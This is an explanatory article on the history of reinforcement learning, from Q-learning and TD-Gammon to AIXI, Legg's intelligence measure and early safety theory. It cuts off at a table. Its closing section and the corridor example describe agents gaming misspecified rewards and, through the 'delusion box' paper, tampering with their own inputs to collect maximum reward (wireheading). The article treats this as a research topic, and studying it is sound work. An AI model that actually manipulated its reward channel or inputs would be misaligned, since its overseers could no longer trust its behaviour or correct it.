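# Reinforcement learning and the origins of safety research on deep-learning agents

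## What learning from trial and error means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the study of agents that learn which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program that plays backgammon or the controller of a robot arm. The environment is everything that responds to those actions, and the reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. RL grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering of control systems, and its central theory was in place by 1989. Around 2013, researchers combined it with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Within a few years, the resulting agents had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and beaten professional players at Go. By then, some people in and around the field were asking what such an agent would do if its reward were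 wrong. Theoretical work on that question dates from the early 2010s, and most of the experimental work dates from 2015 to 2017.

### Rewards instead of right answers

Most machine learning is supervised. Someone labels each training example with the right answer, and the program adjusts itself to bring its own answers closer to the labels. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives only a reward, which scores the action it took without showing which other action would have been better.

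*Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), a retrospective by one of the field's founders, compares the source of the reward to a film critic, who can pan a film without knowing how to make a better one. The critic need not even know what the actions were, just as an observer can judge whether an arm moved smoothly without knowing what nerve signals moved it. RL can therefore be used where no one could write down the correct behaviour, but learning is slower because one number per action gives less information than a label giving the correct action.

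Learning from trial and error raises two difficulties that basic supervised learning does not. The first is that feedback can be delayed. A chess program that loses after sixty moves may receive only a single −1 at the end, even though fifty-nine of the moves were sound. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the term "credit-assignment problem" for the problem of dividing the credit or blame for an outcome among the many decisions that led to it.

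The other difficulty is exploration. An agent finds out what an action is worth only by trying it. If it always repeats the best action it has found so far, it may never find a better one, but if it keeps trying new actions, it gets little reward from what it has learned. A common compromise is the "ε-greedy" rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε, such as 0.1, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

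### The formal problem

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and an expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action. A backgammon position qualifies as a state because what can happen next depends on where the checkers are and whose turn it is, not on the earlier moves.

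A common example is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the best choice in each state depends on how it affects later states.

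A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes on the next step and as 0.81 if it comes two steps after that. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a task that never ends. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

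The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. Rewards are immediate and values are forecasts, and a state with no reward of its own can have a high value because good states tend to follow it. The values of neighbouring states must fit together, and the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses how:

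V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state equals the reward to expect on the next step plus the discounted value of the state to expect after it, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the places they might lead. For control it helps to give a value to each action as well. Let Q(s, a) be the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best action at every step afterwards. Then

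Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where "max" picks out the highest-valued action in the next state. An agent that knew these numbers would need no foresight at all. In each state it could simply take the action with the largest Q, since the number already includes the consequences.

There is one Bellman equation for each state, and if P and R are known, one can solve the whole system by dynamic programming, a family of methods that Bellman developed in the 1950s. The conventional versions sweep repeatedly through every state. On real problems, knowing P and R fully and sweeping through every state both quickly become impractical. In the 1990s Robert Crites, a student of Barto's, worked on a simulated building with four elevators and ten floors, which he estimated to have more than 10²² states. Barto recalls trying to write down the transition probabilities and finding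 it very hard, because they arose from the interaction of passengers, buttons and moving cars and appeared nowhere in the program as numbers. The simulator could still produce one next state after another, which is all a learning method needs. After 60,000 hours of simulated running, which took four days on a workstation, Crites's program had learned a dispatching policy that outperformed the best hand-designed rules his group knew of, though only in simulation.

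### Q-learning and Sarsa

Temporal-difference learning is the idea that lets an agent solve the Bellman equations from experience alone. The agent keeps an estimate for each state or action. After every step it moves the old estimate part of the way toward a better-informed one, made of the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the state it has just reached. It need not wait for the final outcome. Two rules of this kind for learning action values differ in a single term:

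Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the error, the difference between the later estimate and the earlier one. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of this error each update corrects. At 0 the agent learns nothing, and at 1 it discards the old estimate. In Q-learning the later estimate uses the best action available in the next state, regardless of what the agent does next. In Sarsa it uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is named for the five items the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

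Sarsa is therefore "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random exploratory moves. Q-learning is "off-policy" because it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different, more exploratory one. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, first published in 1998, classifies the two methods this way. For example, an agent that walks beside a steep drop and steps at random one time in ten will sometimes fall. Sarsa includes those falls in its estimates for the squares along the edge, so it favours a path further in. Q-learning estimates the value of the same squares as though the agent will make no more random moves.

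Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true optimal values if the Markov decision process is finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Both rules as written assume a table with one entry for each state and action. For large problems, researchers replace the table with a function such as a neural network. A separate family of methods, policy gradients, adjusts the policy directly.

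### A corridor worked by hand

A simple example is a corridor of three cells, A, B and a goal. Every episode, meaning one run from start to finish, begins in A. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other step. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at zero. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so no further reward can follow and the goal's value stays at zero.

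Suppose the agent happens to step right every time in the first three episodes. The action it takes next is then also the best one according to its current estimates, so Q-learning and Sarsa produce the same numbers. Here, "the value of A" means the value of stepping right from A, and likewise for B.

| Episode | New value of A, after the step to B | New value of B, after the step to the goal |
|---|---|---|
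| 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.225 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45 | 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875 |

In the first episode, the agent leaves A before it has seen any reward, so A's value does not change. The step out of B brings the reward, so B's value rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the agent again receives no reward on leaving A, but A's value rises only because the agent arrives in B, whose estimated value is now 0.5. After the third episode, B's value is 0.875 and A's is 0.45. With more episodes, they approach 1 and 0.9, the values that satisfy the Bellman equation.

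Temporal-difference learning handles credit assignment by passing information about the reward back one cell per episode, from the goal towards the agent's starting point. This can be slow, so with ten cells before the goal, the farthest one would still have a value of zero after nine episodes.

A fourth episode can show how the two rules differ. The agent steps from A to B and then, while exploring, steps back to A, an action it has never tried and whose value is still zero. Q-learning uses the value of B's best action, so the value of A rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.875 − 0.45), about 0.619. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent took, so the value of A falls to 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0 − 0.45) = 0.225.

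The same effects, and some messier ones, appear in larger problems. Chris Watkins, who invented Q-learning, describes a teaching demonstration in *Turing Award 2025*, a page of recollections. The agent learns on a grid of 500 by 500 cells, with a small target and a "puddle" of negative rewards beside it. The learned values spread slowly and unevenly outward from the target, and the agent falls into habitual, roundabout paths where it has not yet learned a good route. Starting the estimates too high instead of too low makes the agent try everything, which works on a small grid but wastes enormous effort on a large one. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning supplies "half an algorithm" and that the other half is the control of exploration.

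### From Thorndike to Watkins

The principle is older than computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. Alan Turing sketched a machine with "pleasure" and "pain" inputs along these lines in a 1948 report, and in 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned by trial and error. They soon turned to pattern classification, as most of the field did. According to Barto, many researchers still believed they were studying trial and error when they were studying supervised learning, in which a program corrects its errors against known answers.

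Arthur Samuel's checkers program, published in 1959, was the main exception. It played against itself and scored board positions with a formula whose weights it adjusted as it played. Samuel designed the adjustments to move the current position's score toward the scores of the positions likely to follow, which is the same backward movement as in the corridor example. Bellman's dynamic programming, developed in the same decade, rests on the same operation. Barto reports finding no reference by either man to the other's work. Checkers was far from Bellman's interests, and dynamic programming normally computes from the last stage back to the first, so it did not look like something an agent could do while it was still acting.

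A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist at a United States Air Force laboratory, revived research on trial-and-error learning in the 1970s. He argued that learning researchers had lost sight of the drive to get something from the environment, and he proposed that single neurons are hedonists that seek a local form of pleasure and avoid a local form of pain. In the late 1970s the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess the idea. Andrew Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. In 1983 they and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part of the program chose actions, and another learned to predict the coming penalty. Changes in that prediction served as immediate feedback on each action. In 1988 Sutton set out temporal-difference learning as a general method of prediction.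 He and Barto received the Turing Award in 2025.

Watkins connected reinforcement learning to Bellman's work on dynamic programming. In 1987 he was working on expert systems at the Philips laboratory in Surrey, having left Cambridge without finishing his doctorate. At a workshop in California he asked a speaker about animal learning and was told that it had "all been done". By Watkins's account, Sutton gave him some papers during the coffee break, and he read the one on pole balancing repeatedly on the flight home. The method worked, but he could see no theory that explained why. He found one in the company library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Their methods assumed that the whole Markov decision process was known, and Watkins asked what an agent could learn if it was inside the process and saw only one state at a time. Q-learning was the simplest of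 the answers he worked out, and he submitted it in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, in May 1989. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out a gap in the proof of convergence, and the two fixed it in a joint paper in 1992. Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced Sarsa in 1994.

### The reward comes from outside

All of this theory takes the reward as given. The reward function R(s, a) is part of the definition of a Markov decision process, like the set of states, and the convergence proof guarantees the best policy only for that R. This approach rests on two assumptions.

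The reinforcement learning formalism assumes that the agent cannot change how its reward is computed, though it may know exactly how this is done. The formalism treats the computation as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Nothing guarantees that this assumption holds in a real machine, where the reward comes from a sensor or a piece of software that the agent's actions may be able to alter.

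The other assumption is that the reward is correct, so that an agent which maximises it also does what its designer wanted. This can fail even in the corridor. Suppose the designer, hoping to speed up learning, adds a reward of 0.3 for every arrival in B. Walking from A straight to the goal now gives 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Stepping back and forth between A and B forever gives 0.3 on every second step, which at a discount of 0.9 adds up to 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58. The optimal policy is therefore never to reach the goal, and Q-learning, run properly, will find that policy. Nothing in the mathematics shows that this is a mistake, because the theory defines how good a policy is only in terms of the reward.

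The usual advice is therefore to reward a chess program only for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose. This advice is hard to follow when wins are rare, and Samuel measured his program's play by its advantage in pieces, which in checkers is closely correlated with winning. By 1964, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had described the general danger with the story of a magic talisman that "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Barto quotes him and adds that taking goals this literally does limited harm while learning stays inside a simulation, as it did in the best-known applications of RL up to 2019. In his view, the problem becomes critical once an agent learns in the physical world, or once people deploy there what it has learned in a simulator.

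## TD-Gammon: a neural network that taught itself backgammon

Most interesting problems are far too large for a table of values. The best-known early program to use a neural network instead was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, and by 1995 it played backgammon almost as well as the world's best human players.

### The game and the network

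Backgammon is a race in which two players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 places, called points. Each player has 15 checkers and moves them according to the roll of two dice. The first player to take all 15 off the board wins, and the win counts double (a "gammon") if the opponent has not yet taken any off. A checker alone on a point is a "blot", and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there.

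Backgammon has over 10²⁰ possible positions, according to Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). The deep search that worked in chess didn't help in backgammon because each turn has 21 different dice rolls, with about 20 legal plays for each. That gives several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead, and programmers had usually taken that judgement from human experts. Tesauro's own earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

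*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, lists the 198 numbers that described the board to TD-Gammon's network. Each of the 24 points had four numbers for White's checkers and four for Black's, for a total of 192. Of each four, one marked a blot (a single checker), another marked two or more checkers, a third marked exactly three, and the last grew with every checker beyond three. The other six numbers recorded whose turn it was and how many checkers each side had waiting to re-enter or already off the board. The encoding reflects the rules of the game but contains no advice on strategy.

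These inputs fed a single "hidden" layer, which had 40 units in the earliest version. Each unit multiplied each input by a separate weight, added the results and squashed the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The output layer did the same with the values of the hidden units. Its four outputs represented an ordinary win and a gammon for each side, and the program used them to calculate how many points it could expect to win. The explanation below treats the output as a single number, White's chance of winning.

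On each turn, the program used the network to evaluate the position after each legal play of its dice roll, then chose the play with the best estimate for the side to move. It needed no separate value for each action, because the rules of backgammon determine which position each play leads to.

TD-Gammon trained by self-play, with the same network choosing the moves for both sides. The network's weights were random at the start, so the first games were aimless and often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. The only reward was the result at the end of each game, in line with the advice to reward a program only for winning. This was possible because even random play eventually finishes a game of backgammon.

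### One update with numbers

After every move, the program adjusted its weights by TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning that Sutton had proposed in 1988. Q-learning and Sarsa, as given in the previous section, correct only the latest estimate. TD(λ) also corrects the earlier ones, by an amount that shrinks the further back they lie. For a single weight w, the rule is

change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) eₜ

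eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + ∂Yₜ/∂w

where Yₜ is the network's estimate for position t, and ∂Yₜ/∂w is the slope, meaning how fast that estimate rises as w increases. The quantity eₜ is the eligibility trace, a fading record of how much w has influenced recent estimates. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it fades. Backgammon needs no discount, and there is no reward before the end, so the error is simply the difference between two successive estimates. On the last move, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

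Suppose that λ is 0.7, that the learning rate α is 0.1, and that a game opens as follows:

| Position | Estimate Y | Slope for w | Trace e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.468 |

White then rolls well, and the estimate for position 4 is 0.65. The error is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10, so w rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.468 = 0.00468. Position 3 contributed 0.30 of the 0.468 trace, position 2 contributed 0.07 and position 1 contributed 0.098. The higher estimate at position 4 therefore raises the estimates for all three earlier positions, and for any other position that resembles them. The program made the same calculation for each of the network's roughly 8,000 weights.

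At λ = 0, only position 3 would have counted, and w would have risen by 0.003. At λ = 1, the error would have counted in full for every position back to the start of the game. A trace also speeds up learning in the corridor from the previous section. With λ = 0.5, the value of A would have reached 0.225 in the first episode instead of staying at zero.

### Results against human players

During the first few thousand games, the network learned to hit blots, to avoid leaving its own, and to build blocking points. The best network with the plain board encoding trained for 200,000 games according to Tesauro, or 300,000 according to Sutton and Barto. It played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used expert-designed inputs. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in the "Game Playing" section of their survey of the field, listed its results as "poor" compared with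 those of its successors.

For version 1.0, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which encoded important expert concepts. From version 2.0 on, the program also looked ahead when choosing moves. For each of the four or five plays that seemed best, it averaged over all the dice rolls the opponent might get next, assuming the opponent would make the best reply to each roll. The learning rule stayed the same.

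| Version | Games of self-play | Look-ahead | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | none | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | opponent's next turn | Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and other leading players | lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | opponent's next turn | Robertie | lost 1 point over 40 games |
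| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | one turn further | Neil Kazaros | won 6 points over 20 games |

Robertie and Magriel were former world champions. Robertie estimated that the best earlier commercial program would lose 0.66 points per game against players of this class, whereas version 1.0 lost about a quarter of a point. Most of the gain over Neurogammon therefore came before the program used any look-ahead. It is harder to tell from these matches how much look-ahead added, because version 2.0 also had far more training.

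The matches were also short for a game that depends on dice. Players can double the stake during a game, so a single gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, more than the margin in the 40-game session with Robertie. Better evidence came from "rollouts", in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice to see which move does best. After a large rollout study, Tesauro concluded in 2002 that version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving the checkers and a slight edge in deciding when to double. By then, Boyan (1992) had independently confirmed Tesauro's early results, and other programmers had built strong backgammon programs with similar methods.

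TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about thirty years, nearly every expert had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by leaving a blot on the 5 point, hoping to cover it on the next turn. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured moving one of the two rearmost checkers up a point instead. The program's own rollout could hardly settle the question, but a few players won tournaments with the new move, and by 1995 nearly all experts chose it. Woolsey told Tesauro that the program's positional judgement was "far better than mine", though he found it weak in technical endings that a person could calculate.

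The network's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, while master play often depends on smaller differences. Tesauro's explanation for how it still chose good moves is that a player compares positions that differ by only a few checkers. The network misjudges all of them by about the same amount, so the errors cancel and it ranks them correctly.

### Why other games did not follow

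In 1996, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reported that no experiment with another game had come close to TD-Gammon's success, and about twenty years passed before one did. Sebastian Thrun's chess program learned by playing against GNU Chess, a free program, but Tesauro reported only "encouraging preliminary results" from it. Nicol Schraudolph and colleagues got similarly early results in Go, on a 9 by 9 board instead of the full 19 by 19. An Othello network by Jean-François Isabelle beat a conventional program of intermediate to advanced strength. Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s had reached a good amateur standard but not an expert one.

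Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped. A program that plays itself in a game without chance may keep to a narrow set of positions and settle on a strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had seen such failures in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice push the game into new positions whatever the players intend, so TD-Gammon could always choose the move it rated best and still explore. The dice also help ensure that every game ends, whereas two random players in another game might repeat a cycle forever and never produce a reward. Finally, the dice make the chance of winning, which the network had to learn, vary more smoothly between positions. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes that chance only slightly, but in chess, moving one pawn can turn a won position into a lost one.

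Simple strategies also work fairly well in backgammon. TD-Gammon's early lessons, such as "blots are bad", amount to adding up fixed values for each feature of the board. Tesauro found that this sum already beat typical human beginners, and the network could refine it later. In chess or Go, the value of a piece depends so heavily on the pieces around it that a similar sum might play worse than a beginner, which would leave self-play with little to build on. Some researchers went further than Tesauro and argued that the game and the self-play set-up explained the success better than temporal-difference learning did.

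### How value estimates can diverge

Meanwhile, theorists found that replacing the table of values with an approximation could make learning fail. A minimal example has two states, C and D, with estimated values w and 2w, where w is the only weight. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero, which the approximation represents exactly when w = 0.

Let w start at 1, with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. When the agent moves from C to D, the new target for C is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the error is 0.8 and w rises to 1.08. But D shares the weight, so its estimate also rises, from 2 to 2.16. The next time the agent learns from this move, the target is 1.944 and w rises to about 1.166. w grows by 8 percent with each repetition, and after a hundred repetitions it is about 2,200, although the agent has never received a reward.

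The weight w cannot keep growing if the agent learns only from its own complete episodes. Suppose D leads to the end of the episode with a reward of zero. The update for D then moves its estimate toward zero by multiplying w by 0.6. A full pass through C and D therefore multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, so w shrinks toward the correct value over repeated passes. The estimates grow without bound only when the training data contain the step out of C much more often than the step out of D, which can happen in off-policy learning, where a different policy produced the data.

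Researchers now call the three ingredients of this failure the "deadly triad": function approximation (here, two states that share a weight), bootstrapping (updating an estimate toward another estimate) and off-policy data. Any two of them can be safe without the third. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave the standard demonstration, in which the weights of a linear approximation grow without limit although all the true values are zero. An example named after John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows that more careful fitting does not prevent this growth. It extends the two-state case so that D mostly leads back to itself, and it refits w as closely as possible to both targets on every sweep, counting C and D equally. At a discount of 0.9, with D almost never leading out, w still grows by about 8 percent per sweep.

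In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(λ) converges if the approximation is linear and the data come from the policy being evaluated. They also constructed a nonlinear approximation that diverges even on such data. TD-Gammon avoided off-policy data by learning from its own play, but its network was nonlinear, and no theorem guaranteed that it would converge. Even without diverging, the weights may never converge. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that the weights in two popular algorithms, one of which he identifies as TD-Gammon's, can at worst oscillate within a bounded region. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998) lists known cases in which some other methods swing between the best and worst possible policies, however long training lasts.

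### The turn to linear methods

After these results, much of the field focused on linear approximation, where researchers could prove convergence. In a linear method, the value of a state is a weighted sum of features, and learning changes only the weights. Baird proposed a modified update that is certain to converge, but showed that it can learn very slowly. From 2009, "gradient TD" methods extended the guarantees for linear approximation to off-policy data. These methods did not diverge on Baird's example (Yao, 2023, *Baird Counterexample is Solved*), but they too converged slowly on it.

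A weighted sum relied on people to supply the features. In backgammon, holding one's own 7 point is an asset early on, when it blocks the opponent, but a liability once all the other checkers are home. A weighted sum of the raw board gives the point the same value in both cases unless someone adds a feature to distinguish them. TD-Gammon's hidden units had learned some useful features without human help, which game researchers had wanted since Samuel's time.

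The divergence results do not explain why similar programs did less well at chess and Go, since a program that learns from its own games need not use off-policy data. They did make neural networks look like a poor choice for Q-learning, which is off-policy by design, but the proofs show only that the combination can diverge. In 2013, deep Q-networks combined neural networks, bootstrapping and off-policy data and learned successfully, partly because experience replay, which trains the network on randomly chosen past steps, reduced the instability. Self-play later succeeded in Go as well, even though Go has no dice.

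## Theories of an ideal agent and the safety questions they raised

While most of the field studied what an agent could learn with limited memory and computing time, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what the best possible agent would do without those limits. In the late 1990s he answered with a mathematical definition of such an agent, AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. But the definition is exact, and between 2008 and 2016 a handful of theorists used AIXI and related agents to work out how a very capable reinforcement learner might treat its reward, its own program and the people trying to stop it.

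### Hutter's AIXI

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1964. Suppose a sequence begins 01010101 and the task is to predict the next digit. Countless computer programs print those eight digits and then continue in different ways. Solomonoff kept all of them and gave each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Short programs, which correspond to simple explanations, get the most weight. A program drops out once its output differs from the data.

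Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on what it predicts, like an astronomer following the planets. Hutter added actions and rewards. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, together with a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in one line, for an agent whose life lasts m cycles:

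aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The symbols in round brackets after each sign show what that sign ranges over. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and q is a program that might be the environment. When U runs q on the agent's actions, it outputs a series of observations and rewards. The last sum adds the weights of all programs whose output matches the history so far and one imagined future up to cycle m. This total serves as the probability of that future. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, which isn't discounted because the life is finite. Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the action with the highest average at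 that point. "Argmax" gives the best action itself rather than its value.

This alternation of averaging and maximising is the Bellman equation applied to whole histories instead of states. Unlike a Markov decision process, AIXI does not assume that the present observation contains everything relevant to the future.

For example, suppose that only two programs still fit everything AIXI has observed, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI assigns the shorter one a probability of 80 percent. Under both programs, going left gives a reward of 1. Going right gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 1 for going left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left. With three cycles remaining, going left every time gives a total of 3. Going right once reveals which program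 is correct, and AIXI can then choose the better direction for the other two cycles. That plan has an expected total of 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 3.4, so AIXI tries going right. It needs no ε-greedy rule, because it explores whenever the expected gain from the information outweighs the reward it gives up.

In the same example, if the longer program had 20 bits, AIXI would consider it about a thousand times less likely than its rival and would not try going right unless it had more than 512 cycles left, even if the longer program were the true one. A program's length also depends on the programming language, which is determined by the choice of U. In 2015, Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike proved that a badly chosen U can make AIXI perform badly. This undercut the earlier argument that AIXI is objectively the best agent.

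AIXI is uncomputable because it has to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever, and no general method can pick those out, so researchers can only approximate it. The most successful attempt as of 2012 was MC-AIXI-CTW, developed by Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues, which used a restricted family of models instead of all programs and sampled possible futures instead of listing them. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote that there were hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s and that "it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn them all".

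### Legg's measure of intelligence and his warning

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. If AIXI is an ideally intelligent agent, he reasoned, the same theory should give a way to score other agents. He and Hutter had collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and they condensed them into the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

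Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

where π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. The sum covers all computable environments with rewards on that scale, and simple ones count for more.

A chess computer scores close to zero on this measure. It does very well at chess but is useless in every other environment, and chess has a tiny weight because its rules take many bits to write down. A modest learner that can pick up simple patterns anywhere scores higher. AIXI gets the highest score because its formula maximises the same weighted reward. Like AIXI, the measure depends on U, and nobody can compute it exactly because K is not computable in general. It also counts only reward, so an agent can have a very high score whether or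 not its behaviour is good for anyone.

The last chapter of Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), turns from the mathematics to the consequences of intelligent machines. Legg wrote that the idea of truly intelligent machines was almost taboo among researchers, and he set out only to show that nobody could rule them out. One reason he gave was computing power. By a rough estimate, the human cortex performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed 10¹⁵. He calculated that even if the estimate was a hundred times too low, sufficiently powerful computers were only about ten years away. Researchers might still not know how to program them, and he declined to guess when a theoretical breakthrough might come.

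Legg then took up the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and so on. Legg expected people to begin this process by building a much larger machine soon after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence. Humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength or speed, so he found it hard to imagine what would follow if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. The result might be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

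Legg concluded that anyone who waited until intelligent machines looked imminent would start too late. Societies took centuries to debate principles as simple as racial equality, and they have usually dealt with the ethics of a technology only after it caused trouble. He named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in California, as perhaps the leading group working on the problem. He also observed that its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published nothing in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

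In this chapter, Legg attributed the danger to the power of such a machine. He thought that power "amplifies intention", for good or ill. He did not argue that a reward maximiser would go wrong in some particular way.

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The company aimed to build machines with general intelligence. Legg, who had argued in 2008 that society should prepare for such machines, became its chief scientist. In his thesis he had thanked Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul and Laurent Orseau, who all later worked at DeepMind.

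### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that the ideal agent AIXI would find ways to control the channel through which its reward arrives. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats kept pressing a lever that sent a current into their brains.

In August 2011, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in California, Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau, then at an agricultural university in Paris, presented the idea in mathematical form. Their paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, puts a hypothetical device called the delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes on everything the world sends unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a small program for the box to run, so the agent can make it output anything.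 The box stands for any means by which a real machine might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

They gave the box to four agents. All four plan as AIXI does, weighting possible environments, and differ only in what they maximise and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal | Yes, to send itself the maximum reward |
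| Goal-seeking | Reaching a state in which its observations meet a set goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not constantly, because its own output teaches it nothing |

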